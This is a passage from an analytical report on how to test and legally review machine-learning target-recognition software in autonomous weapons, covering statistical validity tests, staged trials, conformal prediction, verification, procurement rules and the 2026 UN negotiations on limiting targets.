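*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns the discriminant question into a statistical test. For each case, the tester needs the classifier's score, an acceptable proxy for the intended property and an unacceptable one. For a weapon, these proxies might be membership according to captured documents and carrying a rifle, respectively.

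The tester first rescales the scores separately for each proxy, using cases set aside for the purpose, so that the comparison does not depend on how common each property is. The next step is to calculate how badly the score predicts each proxy for person i, and to subtract:

Δᵢ = loss(rifle) − loss(membership)

If the average Δ is above zero, the classifier predicts membership better than it predicts rifles. The test starts from the assumption that it does not, and rejects this only if the evidence is strong enough.

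For example, suppose an armed shepherd has a rescaled score of 0.9 for "carries a rifle" and 0.8 for "member". With squared error, the losses are (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64, so Δ is −0.63, which counts heavily against the classifier. For an armed fighter with the same scores, Δ is only −0.03. The test therefore needs armed civilians and unarmed fighters, because armed fighters provide almost no evidence of which property the classifier predicts.

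Coston tried the method on law school admissions. The test established that the software predicted success at law school better than it predicted applicants' gender, but it could not establish the same for race. One version of the software used a technique meant to remove information about race. The test did not support the conclusion that this technique had worked, although a simple comparison of correlations would have suggested that it had. That version's predictions had a correlation of 0.10 with race and between 0.14 and 0.21 with the measures of success.

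A pass is evidence only that the software does not rely on the proxy the tester named, so software that passes for rifles may still rely on trenches. A failure is inconclusive because the test may have had too few cases. The acceptable proxy must also be closer to the intended property than the unacceptable one. If the annotators had inferred membership from rifles, the two proxies would be identical and every Δ would be zero, so the software could not pass, which would be a useful warning.

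*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes sensitivity analyses, which calculate how much label error a conclusion can withstand. A tester who suspected that 10 per cent of the membership records were wrong could use one to check whether a pass would still hold with that much error.

### Hiding the target or the background

Shaya hid the vehicle in each radar image and found that networks could still identify most vehicles from the surrounding ground. The hidden area must not itself reveal the vehicle's identity, so Shaya used a square of fixed size and adjusted the contrast using only the visible pixels. Including the hidden pixels could have let the vehicle's brightness affect the rest of the image.

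Hiding the background tests different things depending on whether it is done before or after training. Shaya trained new networks on the altered images, which measures how much information each part of the image contains. Belloni and colleagues, whose work Shaya summarizes, altered the images after training, which is closer to measuring what an existing network uses. Their network's accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent without the background and to 27 per cent without the vehicle. Part of that fall may have happened because the network had never trained on images with blank areas. Geng and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping in a different background, and accuracy still fell to between 50 and 60 per cent.

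To apply the check to people, a tester could cover every person in a set of recordings and train a classifier on what is left. If the classifier still predicts the labels well, the background, such as trenches or streets, contains a possible shortcut. The labels do not need to be correct, because the check measures how well the background predicts the annotators' labels, right or wrong.

Hiding the background cannot reveal shortcuts based on what a person carries or wears, such as a rifle or a type of jacket, and it cannot show that the labels are right. Shaya recommends publishing both controls next to any accuracy figure, but the proposal is for radar recognition research and is not a requirement for weapons.

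### Changing one property at a time

A paired test uses two versions of a scene that differ in a single property. A man might hold a rifle in one version and a spade in the other, with the same clothes, place and light. The tester runs the software on both and counts how often its answer changes. The test requires agreement on whether the change should affect the answer, but not on whether the man is actually a fighter or a civilian. For instance, replacing a jacket with a robe should not change the software's answer from civilian to fighter.

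Deng (2023), in *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a UNIDIR primer, notes that computer-generated pictures suit such comparisons because developers can change one characteristic at a time. The US Army Research Laboratory used this approach to study camera angle. Its classifier performed worst when the camera looked straight down and improved as the view became more slanted, a pattern that a single score for all the pictures would have hidden. The researchers suspected that the cause was training on pictures taken from the ground.

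The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out how to test AI-enabled and autonomous military systems, lists related techniques. Combinatorial testing varies several conditions systematically, for example by pairing every type of weather with every type of terrain. Differential testing gives two programs the same input and examines the cases where their outputs differ. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes software the company built for the Pentagon that alters images to match particular sensors. These tools mostly change the viewing conditions. A tester could vary rifles and clothing in the same way, but would have to think of each property first.

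It can be hard to change only one thing in a paired test. An actor with a spade may stand differently from one with a rifle, and the software may respond to the stance. A paired test also cannot cover membership of an armed group, because changing a man's membership may change nothing in the picture.

### Staged trials and synthetic data

In a staged trial, the organizers tell an actor to lie down, pick up a rifle or raise both hands, and they use the instruction as the label. This removes much of the guesswork from labelling visible acts and produces examples of rare ones.

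*Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), separates tests of a model on its own from tests of the whole system. Operational tests should use representative missions, a realistic environment and realistic adversaries. DoD Manual 5000.101 also requires an independent test set that testers withhold from the developers. The set must share no examples with the training data and must include some from outside the conditions covered in training. Withholding the set makes it harder for developers to adjust the software to the test, but it does not correct wrong labels.

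Good results with actors may not carry over to a battlefield, where people are exhausted or terrified. The actors' assigned roles also can't replace real status.

Assigned roles could still be useful as a control. Suppose the organizers tell ten men that they are fighters and ten that they are civilians, and all twenty wear ordinary clothes and load trucks the same way. If the software separated the two groups better than chance, it would have to be using a difference the organizers had overlooked, perhaps newer trucks for the "fighters". Coston compares this kind of check to a placebo in medicine, because the tester looks for an effect where there should be none.

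Synthetic data gives the tester even more control. A program generates the scene, so it can automatically label everything in it. According to Deng, the program can also produce combinations of weather, angle and distance that drones have never recorded. Deng describes the use of synthetic data in international security as mostly experimental so far.

The main weakness of synthetic data is what Deng calls the reality gap. Generated pictures differ slightly from real ones, and networks often learn to exploit the differences. Synthetic data can also reproduce its designers' assumptions. If a program gives every fighter a rifle, each label is correct within the simulation, but a network can still learn to identify fighters by their rifles.

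Simulated trials of whole weapons depend on assumptions too. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes running a digital copy of an autonomous weapon through generated scenarios to assess its ethical decisions. In its example, the paper assumes that the weapon's classifier is at least 88 per cent accurate and detects 92 per cent of non-combatants. The simulation could therefore show how the weapon would behave if these figures were correct, but not whether they are.

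### Abstention with a guarantee

Software that must always output a label will classify people it has no basis for classifying. Conformal prediction adds a rule for when to abstain, along with a mathematical guarantee. The tester needs a trained classifier and a calibration set of labelled cases the developers did not use for training.

Suppose a tester has 999 calibration cases and accepts an error rate α of 5 per cent. For each case, the tester calculates how poorly the label fits, for example as one minus the score for that class. The limit is the 950th-smallest value. For a new person, the software calculates the same value for each possible label and keeps every label whose value is no higher than the limit. It gives an answer if only one label remains, and abstains if both "fighter" and "civilian" remain or neither does.

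The guarantee is

P(the correct label is among those kept) ≥ 1 − α

The conformal prediction guarantee holds for any classifier, though a poor one will abstain more often. *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (2024) explains that the scores measuring poor fit must be exchangeable. In practice, the new cases and the calibration cases must look as if they were all drawn at random from the same source. The paper applies the method to forecasts of deaths in conflict, and there seems to be no published use of it for weapon targeting.

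The 95 per cent guarantee applies to all the software's answers taken together, so single-label answers can be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. Suppose the software keeps both labels for 800 of 1,000 people and a single label for the other 200. Answers that keep both labels always include the correct one, so all 50 errors the guarantee permits could fall among the 200 single-label answers, making a quarter of them wrong.

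The errors can also fall mainly on a small group. If 20 of the 1,000 people are surrendering, the software could misclassify all of them and still classify 98 per cent of people correctly. Testers can calibrate each class separately to prevent this, but they would need enough correctly labelled examples of people surrendering.

Under the guarantee, an output is "correct" if it matches the kind of label in the calibration set. If annotators consistently labelled armed shepherds "fighter", the software can meet its guarantee by doing the same. The guarantee lapses when conditions change, for instance when armed shepherds arrive in a valley where they were rare during calibration. Abstention protects people only if the weapon does not fire when the software abstains.

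### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another safeguard is to compare what the weapon's sensors record in use with its training data. DataEval, a software toolkit that works with the Pentagon's AI testing tools, can do this for images by comparing their statistics. It looks for outliers (unusual single images) and drift (a gradual change across many images). If the first snowfall or a change of camera triggered a warning, a commander could withdraw the weapon.

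A warning shows that the images have changed, but not that the software's answers are wrong. The absence of a warning is weak evidence of safety, because a soldier raising his hands in a familiar trench and uniform may look much like the soldiers in the training data. The comparison would also miss a change in the legal rules for membership. According to its documentation, DataEval does not address adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand deliberate deception.

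Drift becomes apparent only after the system has collected enough new images, and an autonomous weapon may already have attacked by then. A detector might have flagged some of the vehicles missing from the library in Shaya's experiment, but Shaya did not test one.

### Explanations and internal representations

Saliency methods calculate which parts of a picture most affect a classifier's score, and usually display the result as a heat map. Kitware supplies a toolkit of such methods for military testing. They can reveal that a classifier is using a shortcut. In another study that Shaya summarizes, Heiligers and Huizing examined a radar network that was 97.6 per cent accurate. The heat maps indicated that it relied on the background for six of the ten vehicle types.

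Saliency maps need testing because some are not good evidence of what a network learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency methods produced very similar maps even after the researchers replaced a network's learned parameters with random numbers. Even a reliable map shows only where the important pixels are, not why they matter. If it highlights a soldier's raised hands, the software may be using his posture, his bare skin or the absence of a rifle.

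Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as "arms raised" from the numbers that a network calculates between the picture and the answer. If the probe succeeds, those numbers contain information about the property, but the network's answer may not depend on it. To find out, researchers have to alter the relevant numbers and see whether the answer changes.

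Probing comes from general machine learning research. A probe needs labelled examples of the property it is meant to detect. These are easy to make for raised arms but very hard to obtain for membership of an armed group.

### Formal verification

Formal verification replaces individual trials with a mathematical proof. It requires the classifier and an exact statement about how it must behave. For example, if f(x) is the score for surrender in picture x, and t is the threshold for reporting it, the statement could be

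f(x′) > t for every picture x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε

Formal verification uses a program to try to prove that a classifier's label stays the same under every permitted change to an image, or to find a changed image that gets a different label. For large networks, the program may run out of time before it does either. A proof covers all the permitted changes, far more than anyone could test one by one, but it does not cover an image of a different soldier in a different place.

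Proving that software recognizes surrender in general would require defining surrender as a formula about pixels. Developers use machine learning because nobody can write that formula. Proofs are more useful for the rules around the classifier. For instance, a proof could establish that a weapon never fires after its classifier has reported a surrender or abstained, although the classifier might still miss a surrender.

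The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends formal methods as a complement to physical tests. Researchers are also working on verification for machines that rely on cameras, as in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025). So far, developers seem to rarely use these techniques. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) surveyed people who build autonomous systems about how they had checked the autonomous functions. Automated analysis of models, which could include formal proof, came last at 3 per cent. Only 34 people answered the question, so the figure is rough.

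### A test plan for surrender

Suppose testers want to know whether software responds to raised hands, one way infantry surrender. They stage 100 scenes with different actors, places and lighting, and film each scene four times, once for each combination of the actor's hands (down or raised) and his rifle (slung across his chest or lying on the ground). They keep everything else as similar as possible. The table gives invented counts of the scenes in which the software reports a surrender.

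| | Rifle slung | Rifle on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Hands down | 1 | 75 |
| Hands raised | 5 | 90 |

If surrendering soldiers in ordinary footage have usually put down their rifles, this software would recognize about 90 per cent of them. But it responds mostly to whether the rifle has been put down. Raising the hands adds only 4 reports in one column and 15 in the other, while putting down the rifle adds 74 or 85. The software would almost always miss a soldier who raised his hands with his rifle still slung.

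If raising the hands took the count from near 0 to near 100 in both columns, that would be strong evidence that the software responds to the sign itself. The testers could strengthen that evidence by digitally covering the actors' arms, which should make most reports of surrender disappear, and by swapping the backgrounds, which should change very little. They would also need scenes in which a man raises his hands for another reason, such as climbing a wall. Even 100 successes in 100 scenes could not rule out a failure rate of about 3 per cent.

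Several other checks could not establish whether the software relies on raised hands or on a rifle on the ground. If the two usually occur together, either rule could produce a high score on held-back footage. Additional annotators might correct some labels, but both rules would still fit the corrected set. Conformal prediction would limit the errors on similar footage without showing which sign the software uses. A heat map might lead the testers to suspect the rifle, and they could then investigate with paired scenes. A formal proof about small changes in brightness would not concern the hands.

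Even with better filming, the trial could not show whether a surrender is sincere, because actors told to feign surrender would raise their hands in the same way. The trial also covers only raised hands, so testers would need separate scenes for other signs of surrender, such as those tank crews use, and for wounded soldiers who cannot lift their arms. There appear to be no published results from a trial like this.

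### Visible signs and legal status

Most of these checks require either correct labels or a description of the right behaviour in terms a sensor can record. Testers can have both when the task is to identify a tank's model. For surrender, they can describe and stage the outward sign but not the intention. For membership of an armed group, they may have neither correct labels nor a usable description.

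Colijn and Podar argue that autonomous weapons can deliver their claimed gains in precision only if potential targets can be sorted into categories. Technical checks can provide good evidence about visible categories. For status and intent, their most useful results are often negative. A construct-validity test may suggest that the software predicts rifles about as well as membership, and a staged trial may show that it cannot distinguish between people with different roles whose actions look the same. Captured documents can provide some reliable labels for membership, but a weapon's sensors still do not record membership.

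The table lists what each method can contribute and where it has been proposed or used.

| Method | Gap it can narrow | Gap it leaves | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several annotators and models of their errors | Individual labelling mistakes | Mistakes that annotators share | Statistics and general machine learning |
| "Cannot tell" labels | False certainty in the data | The missing answer | General; a similar option in a military medical competition |
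| Construct-validity tests | A proxy that measures something else | Proxies that nobody thought to test | Social science and general machine learning |
| Hiding the target or background | Shortcuts in the surroundings | Shortcuts on the target; wrong labels | Radar target recognition |
| Paired tests | Reliance on a chosen visible property | Properties that do not change the picture | General and military testing |
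| Staged trials | Uncertain labels for visible acts; rare cases | Realism, status and intention | Military testing |
| Synthetic data | Missing combinations of conditions | The reality gap; designers' assumptions | General and military |
| Conformal prediction | Answers given despite high uncertainty | New conditions; wrong labels | General machine learning |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Visible changes in conditions | Exceptions that look familiar; changes in the law | Military testing |
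| Saliency maps and probes | Hidden reliance on part of the picture | Why that part matters; whether the labels are right | Military testing for saliency; general for probes |
| Formal verification | Small untested variations; faulty firing rules | Concepts that nobody can define in terms of sensor data | General and military testing |

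## Legal review, procurement and limits on what may be targeted

A staged trial might show that software recognizes raised hands but cannot tell a fighter from a civilian when both are loading trucks. Government lawyers, buyers and commanders then each make part of the decision about whether an army may use that software in a particular weapon, and against which targets. Governments have also spent years negotiating rules that could exclude some targets altogether.

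### Legal review before a weapon enters service

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Each state reviews its own weapons. The article sets no procedure and does not require publication, so outsiders rarely learn what the reviewers examined.

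Before reviewers can study the effects of a weapon with a learned target profile, as they would study how far an ordinary shell's fragments fly, they have to find out what it would attack. A category name such as "infantry" is too vague to tell them, so they should probably start with the instructions the annotators followed. If annotators had to label every person in uniform "infantry", reviewers can conclude before any test that the software has not been trained to exclude soldiers who are surrendering.

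Reviewers would also need to know what evidence the annotators had besides the image, and how many labels were checked against independent records. They could not learn either from a test score of 98 per cent. The same score would be more informative for warships, because a ship's type usually indicates its legal status. Under Article 36, reviewers could approve the software for use against warships on the open sea and reject it for use against people.

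In *Combat Code Compliance*, Afina argues for repeated review and for "precautions in data", which means applying the legal duty to take precautions while developers are still preparing the data, well before any attack. Acting this early makes sense because a commander about to launch a weapon cannot correct a label that treats armed shepherds as fighters. The people who ran the labelling could have added a "cannot tell" category a year earlier. Such precautions could make developers record that a fact was not observed, though they would not reveal the fact itself.

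Afina also objects, in a passage that Sari quotes, that the debate about lethal autonomous weapons is too narrow because other software raises as many legal questions about targeting. Article 36, for example, covers both weapons and any "means or method of warfare". An autonomous weapon is plainly a weapon, but lawyers can dispute whether software that only proposes targets falls into either category. A state might therefore review a model for use in a drone but not review the same model for use at a headquarters.

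During the UN talks in September 2026, UNIDIR ran workshops on realistic scenarios for autonomous weapons, each with questions about legal compliance (UNODA, 2026). Reviewers could use these scenarios to examine training data. For each person in a scenario, they could ask which label the annotators would have chosen and whether the data contain anyone similar.

### Software that changes after its review

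A review covers only the version the reviewers examined. The ICRC considers a weapon potentially indiscriminate by nature if machine learning can change its functioning after activation, because the user can no longer predict what it will do. The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) is milder. It says states should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.

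Sari raises a related concern about the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael. Rafael says the weapon learns the characteristics of a target type before the strike. Sari thinks the distinction between applying a human legal judgement and making a new one would become less clear if such a weapon also adjusted its own target profile, or the certainty it needed for a match.

Retraining between missions is probably more common, since developers have to keep up with changes in the enemy's camouflage. The GGE's draft calls for a new review if a modification has a "significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects or engages targets. Average accuracy is a poor measure of that impact. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, copies of a classifier had almost identical scores but typically disagreed on a quarter of ordinary photographs.

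Suppose a new version still agrees with 98 per cent of 10,000 test labels but gives a different answer for 150 people. If there are only two classes, 75 of those answers used to match the label and no longer do, while the other 75 match it for the first time. Reviewers could ask for a list of all 150 and look first at anyone who is wounded or surrendering. This is much faster than repeating the whole review, but it covers only the kinds of people in the test recordings.

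### What a buyer can demand

A military buyer can refuse to pay for software that comes without evidence. In 2026 SIPRI published a report on procurement and responsible military AI, co-written by Netta Goussac. According to UNODA, it examines how states are changing their procurement processes to adopt military AI faster, and why they should use those changes to implement their legal obligations. During procurement, states also carry out legal reviews and specify how people will work with a system.

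A contract could require the supplier to provide its label definitions, its annotators' disagreement rate, an estimated label error rate and access to test data. The error estimate needs careful wording. If a buyer draws 400 labels at random and investigators check them against the facts and find 20 wrong, the error rate is probably between about 3 and 7 per cent. Investigators can check labels that name a tank's model because they can trace the vehicle.

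For people's status, they might establish the facts in only 100 of the 400 cases. If 5 of those 100 labels were wrong, a supplier could truthfully report an error rate of 5 per cent among the labels it had checked. But the share of wrong labels in the whole sample could be from about 1 to 76 per cent, depending on how many of the 300 unsettled cases were also mislabelled. A useful contract would therefore require the supplier to report the number of unsettled cases as well as the error rate.

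Suppliers may be unable or unwilling to provide the data. Companies that train software on Ukraine's platform cannot download the recordings, so they could not pass them to a buyer. Governments may resist too. Before the GGE adopted its report in September 2026, Türkiye said for the record that the report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data sets, according to a United Nations transcript. Secrecy has a military purpose, since an enemy with the data could search for disguises that the software misses.

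Buyers can reduce their dependence on the supplier by keeping their own test set, with verified labels and many exceptions such as armed civilians. They could also send inspectors to examine a sample of the training data where it is stored. Both measures take time, which may be scarce in a procurement process designed to speed up adoption.

### Testing rules in the United States

The US Department of Defense sets its requirements for these weapons in Directive 3000.09. The version of 25 January 2023, which Sari's 2026 paper still cites, requires realistic tests during development and before operational use. The weapon must function as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. It must also complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or seek further input from the operator.

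After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work. A change in the operating environment may also require new tests. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exemptions include some operator-supervised defensive systems that attack materiel.

The directive's requirement to test against adaptive adversaries addresses a serious weakness of ordinary test sets, which the Marines who hid under a cardboard box demonstrated. But the directive sets no limit on the label error rate, so a weapon could pass a realistic trial that graded it against faulty labels. It also does not prohibit weapons that select people as targets.

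Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, doubts that realistic simulations can reliably test complex weapons. It argues that they indicate only how "simpler, deterministic" systems will behave. Determinism is not quite the right distinction, because a trained classifier can always give the same answer for the same image and still fail on an image unlike any in the test. The objection is stronger when based on complexity, because a simulation contains only the situations its designers included.

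### Who verifies the target

Even an approved weapon may be used only against lawful targets, and Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify that its targets are lawful. Sari's four elements of verification, from gathering information to individuating the target, help show where the problem with learned labels arises.

Sari compares how people and machines would share this work when using the Harpy, which looks for hostile radars, and in a hypothetical use of a weapon like the SPICE-250, which searches an area for mobile air defences and self-propelled artillery.

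| Element | Harpy | Weapon with learned image recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Staff compile a library of signals; the weapon detects emissions | Staff define the target categories; the weapon films the area |
| Assessing reliability | The weapon compares a signal with the library, to a level of certainty that people have set | The weapon compares an object with learned features, to a level of certainty that people have set |
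| Legal characterization | People decide before launch that hostile radars are military objectives | People decide before launch that both categories are military objectives |
| Individuation | The weapon finds that this emitter is a hostile radar | The weapon finds that this object belongs to a category, and tracks it until impact |

The Harpy confirms its target by detecting a hostile radar emission, the feature that defines its target category. A weapon that relies on learned proxies is only as reliable as the link between those proxies and the legally relevant property. That link may be strong for artillery, but when the property is membership of an armed group, even a perfect match with the learned features could leave a person's legal status unresolved.

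The ICRC and Sari disagree about when the duty to verify must be complete. The ICRC holds that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. Because they do not intervene after activating an autonomous weapon, they must decide this beforehand for every strike it might carry out, across its whole area and period of operation, and allow for foreseeable changes. The ICRC wants limits on targets, area and duration partly because nobody could assess all this without them.

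Sari replies that the duty concerns the specific person or object under attack, which nobody has identified when the weapon is activated, so the duty continues until the weapon has selected its target. If people had to perform every legal step themselves, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari therefore argues that a machine may perform any of the four elements if it meets the standard the law sets for people. Other things being equal, people must take part where they could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine.

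The ICRC's position is easiest to defend when there are few possible targets. If a commander knows that the only ships in a stretch of sea are enemy warships, and that no other ships can arrive before the weapon shuts down, the commander has in effect checked every possible target in advance. Sari's objection is stronger when a weapon searches a large area with mixed traffic.

They also differ over how to handle doubt about whether a person is a civilian. Sari argues that software can apply the presumption of civilian status by holding fire whenever its confidence in a match falls below a set level. That works only if doubtful cases receive low scores. If annotators labelled armed shepherds "fighter", the software may give a shepherd a very high score, and the threshold would not stop it from firing. Sari treats the adequacy of the programming as a separate question, but the adequacy of a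 learned system depends partly on its labels.

Setting the required level of certainty is hard because governments describe it differently. According to Sari, the United Kingdom gives the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt", while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Norway's manual permits an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful.

The software in the earlier example wrongly marks 2 per cent of civilians. A mark alone would meet Norway's standard if 50 of 1,000 people were fighters, but would fall far short if only 5 were. The score the software needs therefore depends on the population as well as on the manual. The Norwegian manual also requires attackers to identify a person again if they lose sight of him, so a mark would be only part of the evidence.

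### Whether an operator can supply the missing fact

An operator can add facts that the sensors miss to the target profile before launch, but they may go out of date. Suppose an army has requisitioned 50 lorries and returns 2 per cent of the remaining ones to their owners every hour. A weapon that recognizes the lorries by their model and markings cannot tell which have gone back. After t hours, the expected number in civilian use is

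50 × (1 − 0.98ᵗ)

This is 1 lorry after one hour and about 11 after twelve hours. A short mission therefore reduces the risk considerably. The problem hardly arises for tanks, because they do not return to civilian owners.

An operator could instead check each target while the weapon is searching. Suppose the software has marked 48 fighters and 19 civilians, who all look alike on the video. If the operator has only the same video and rejects half of each group, civilians still make up 28 per cent of the remaining targets. If an informant's report allows the operator to reject 15 of the civilians and none of the fighters, the share falls to about 8 per cent, because the report adds information that the video lacks. As the Kabul strike showed, somebody would also have to make sure that the report was about the people on the screen.

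A weapon is decision support if an operator must approve every strike, but it remains autonomous if the operator can only veto strikes. The ICRC notes that people already supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Supervision needs little extra information when the target is an incoming missile, but when the target is a man carrying a sack, a veto is useful only if the operator can find out what is in the sack before the weapon fires.

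Civilian harm near the target raises a similar difficulty, because nobody can estimate it before knowing where the target is. Sari says the weapon could send its information back to a person, make the assessment itself, or break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. The last option avoids some of the labelling problem, because a weapon that broke off whenever it detected anyone near a tank would not need to determine whether that person was a civilian, and annotators can often see that a person is present. It would still miss people inside buildings. Sari also expects such caution to severely limit the weapon's usefulness.

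### Limits on what may be targeted

The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording that covers any weapon triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact" and any whose target profile represents people. The ban would apply even to weapons that attack only uniformed soldiers. Other autonomous weapons would be allowed to attack only objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

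These limits would remove many of the cases in which labels fail. Developers would not need to label people as members of an armed group, because target profiles could not represent people. Restricting targets to military objectives by nature would exclude vehicles and buildings whose status depends on their current use, such as requisitioned lorries.

Even with limits on what may be targeted, a weapon could mistake a bus for a tank, or recognize a tank correctly and attack a crew that was surrendering. Such limits reduce the number of facts that must be inferred from sensor data, so they complement testing but do not replace it.

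The ICRC's objections to autonomous weapons that target people go beyond recognition errors. It finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, including against wounded and surrendering soldiers. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Better labels would not prevent that spread, since a weapon that recognizes people accurately could be more attractive to a murderer.

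The legal scholar Joshua Hughes examines deep learning and target recognition in a chapter for the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*. He accepts that such software could comply with the law in very narrow circumstances, but concludes that fully autonomous weapons should not use it to recognize targets unless it can understand context and people can understand how it works. His objection applies to deep-learning software whether it recognizes tanks or people, but would not cover a Harpy with a fixed library of signals.

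The United States and Russia are among the states that consider existing law sufficient. Their position has a reasonable basis, because the law already forbids attacks on civilians and on anyone hors de combat, whatever the weapon. A ban on a whole category of target would also exclude uses that might be safe, such as attacking a trench system that civilians left long ago with a weapon that had passed every test.

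The trench is a weaker example than it appears, because soldiers in a front-line trench are also especially likely to be wounded or to surrender. Testing could justify the weapon only if it measured how often the software recognizes wounded or surrendering soldiers, which requires examples that seem very scarce. Existing law and careful testing may well be enough when the target is a radar or a warship, but when the targets are people, that argument relies on test results that nobody has published and, for results about a person's status, that may be impossible to obtain.

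Current practice partly supports the ICRC's proposed limits. Armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against objects such as missiles and radars, so many existing systems would already comply. This practice may change because Ukraine's training data already include infantry.

### The negotiations from June to November 2026

The GGE repeatedly revised its draft provisions on data, testing and targets. The December 2025 draft asked states to test weapons, including through "realistic simulations", and to reduce unintended bias, "including bias in data sets". It also limited the weapons' targets to "military objects". The ICRC later cited this clause as a precedent for limiting targets to military objectives by nature, but "military objects" is a broader term that could include a requisitioned lorry while soldiers are using it.

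According to Sari, the June 2026 draft stated that the weapons "must only be used" in accordance with the law, where an earlier version used "may". It called for the weapons' identification, selection and engagement functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Under the draft, human judgement and control were necessary but did not have to be constant or direct. Sari criticizes the draft for leaving open which parts of target verification a machine may perform.

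By July the draft no longer limited target types and did not ban targeting people. The ICRC regretted both omissions but called the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. It especially wanted to keep the requirement for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments".

On 3 September the chair circulated a revision. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not accept certain terms as agreed legal language, and added explanations in the hope of keeping them. He also adjusted the paragraph on legal reviews to allow for states' differing obligations. Switzerland called the text a minimum basis for moving forward and warned against weakening it further.

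The group adopted its report by consensus the next day, as its chair later confirmed in a speech. The final text no longer explicitly includes the June draft's standards of predictability and explainability, but developers and buyers can still adopt them voluntarily. Türkiye said it accepted the report on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations.

In November the convention's review conference had to decide what to do with this material. Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Anews reported that the ICRC pointed to wider support in the UN General Assembly, where 163 states had backed a call for negotiations the month before.

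The compromise allows the experts to use their new two-year mandate to recommend a binding protocol, and limits on target types or requirements for testing could return to the text. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block the protocol or the return of those provisions.
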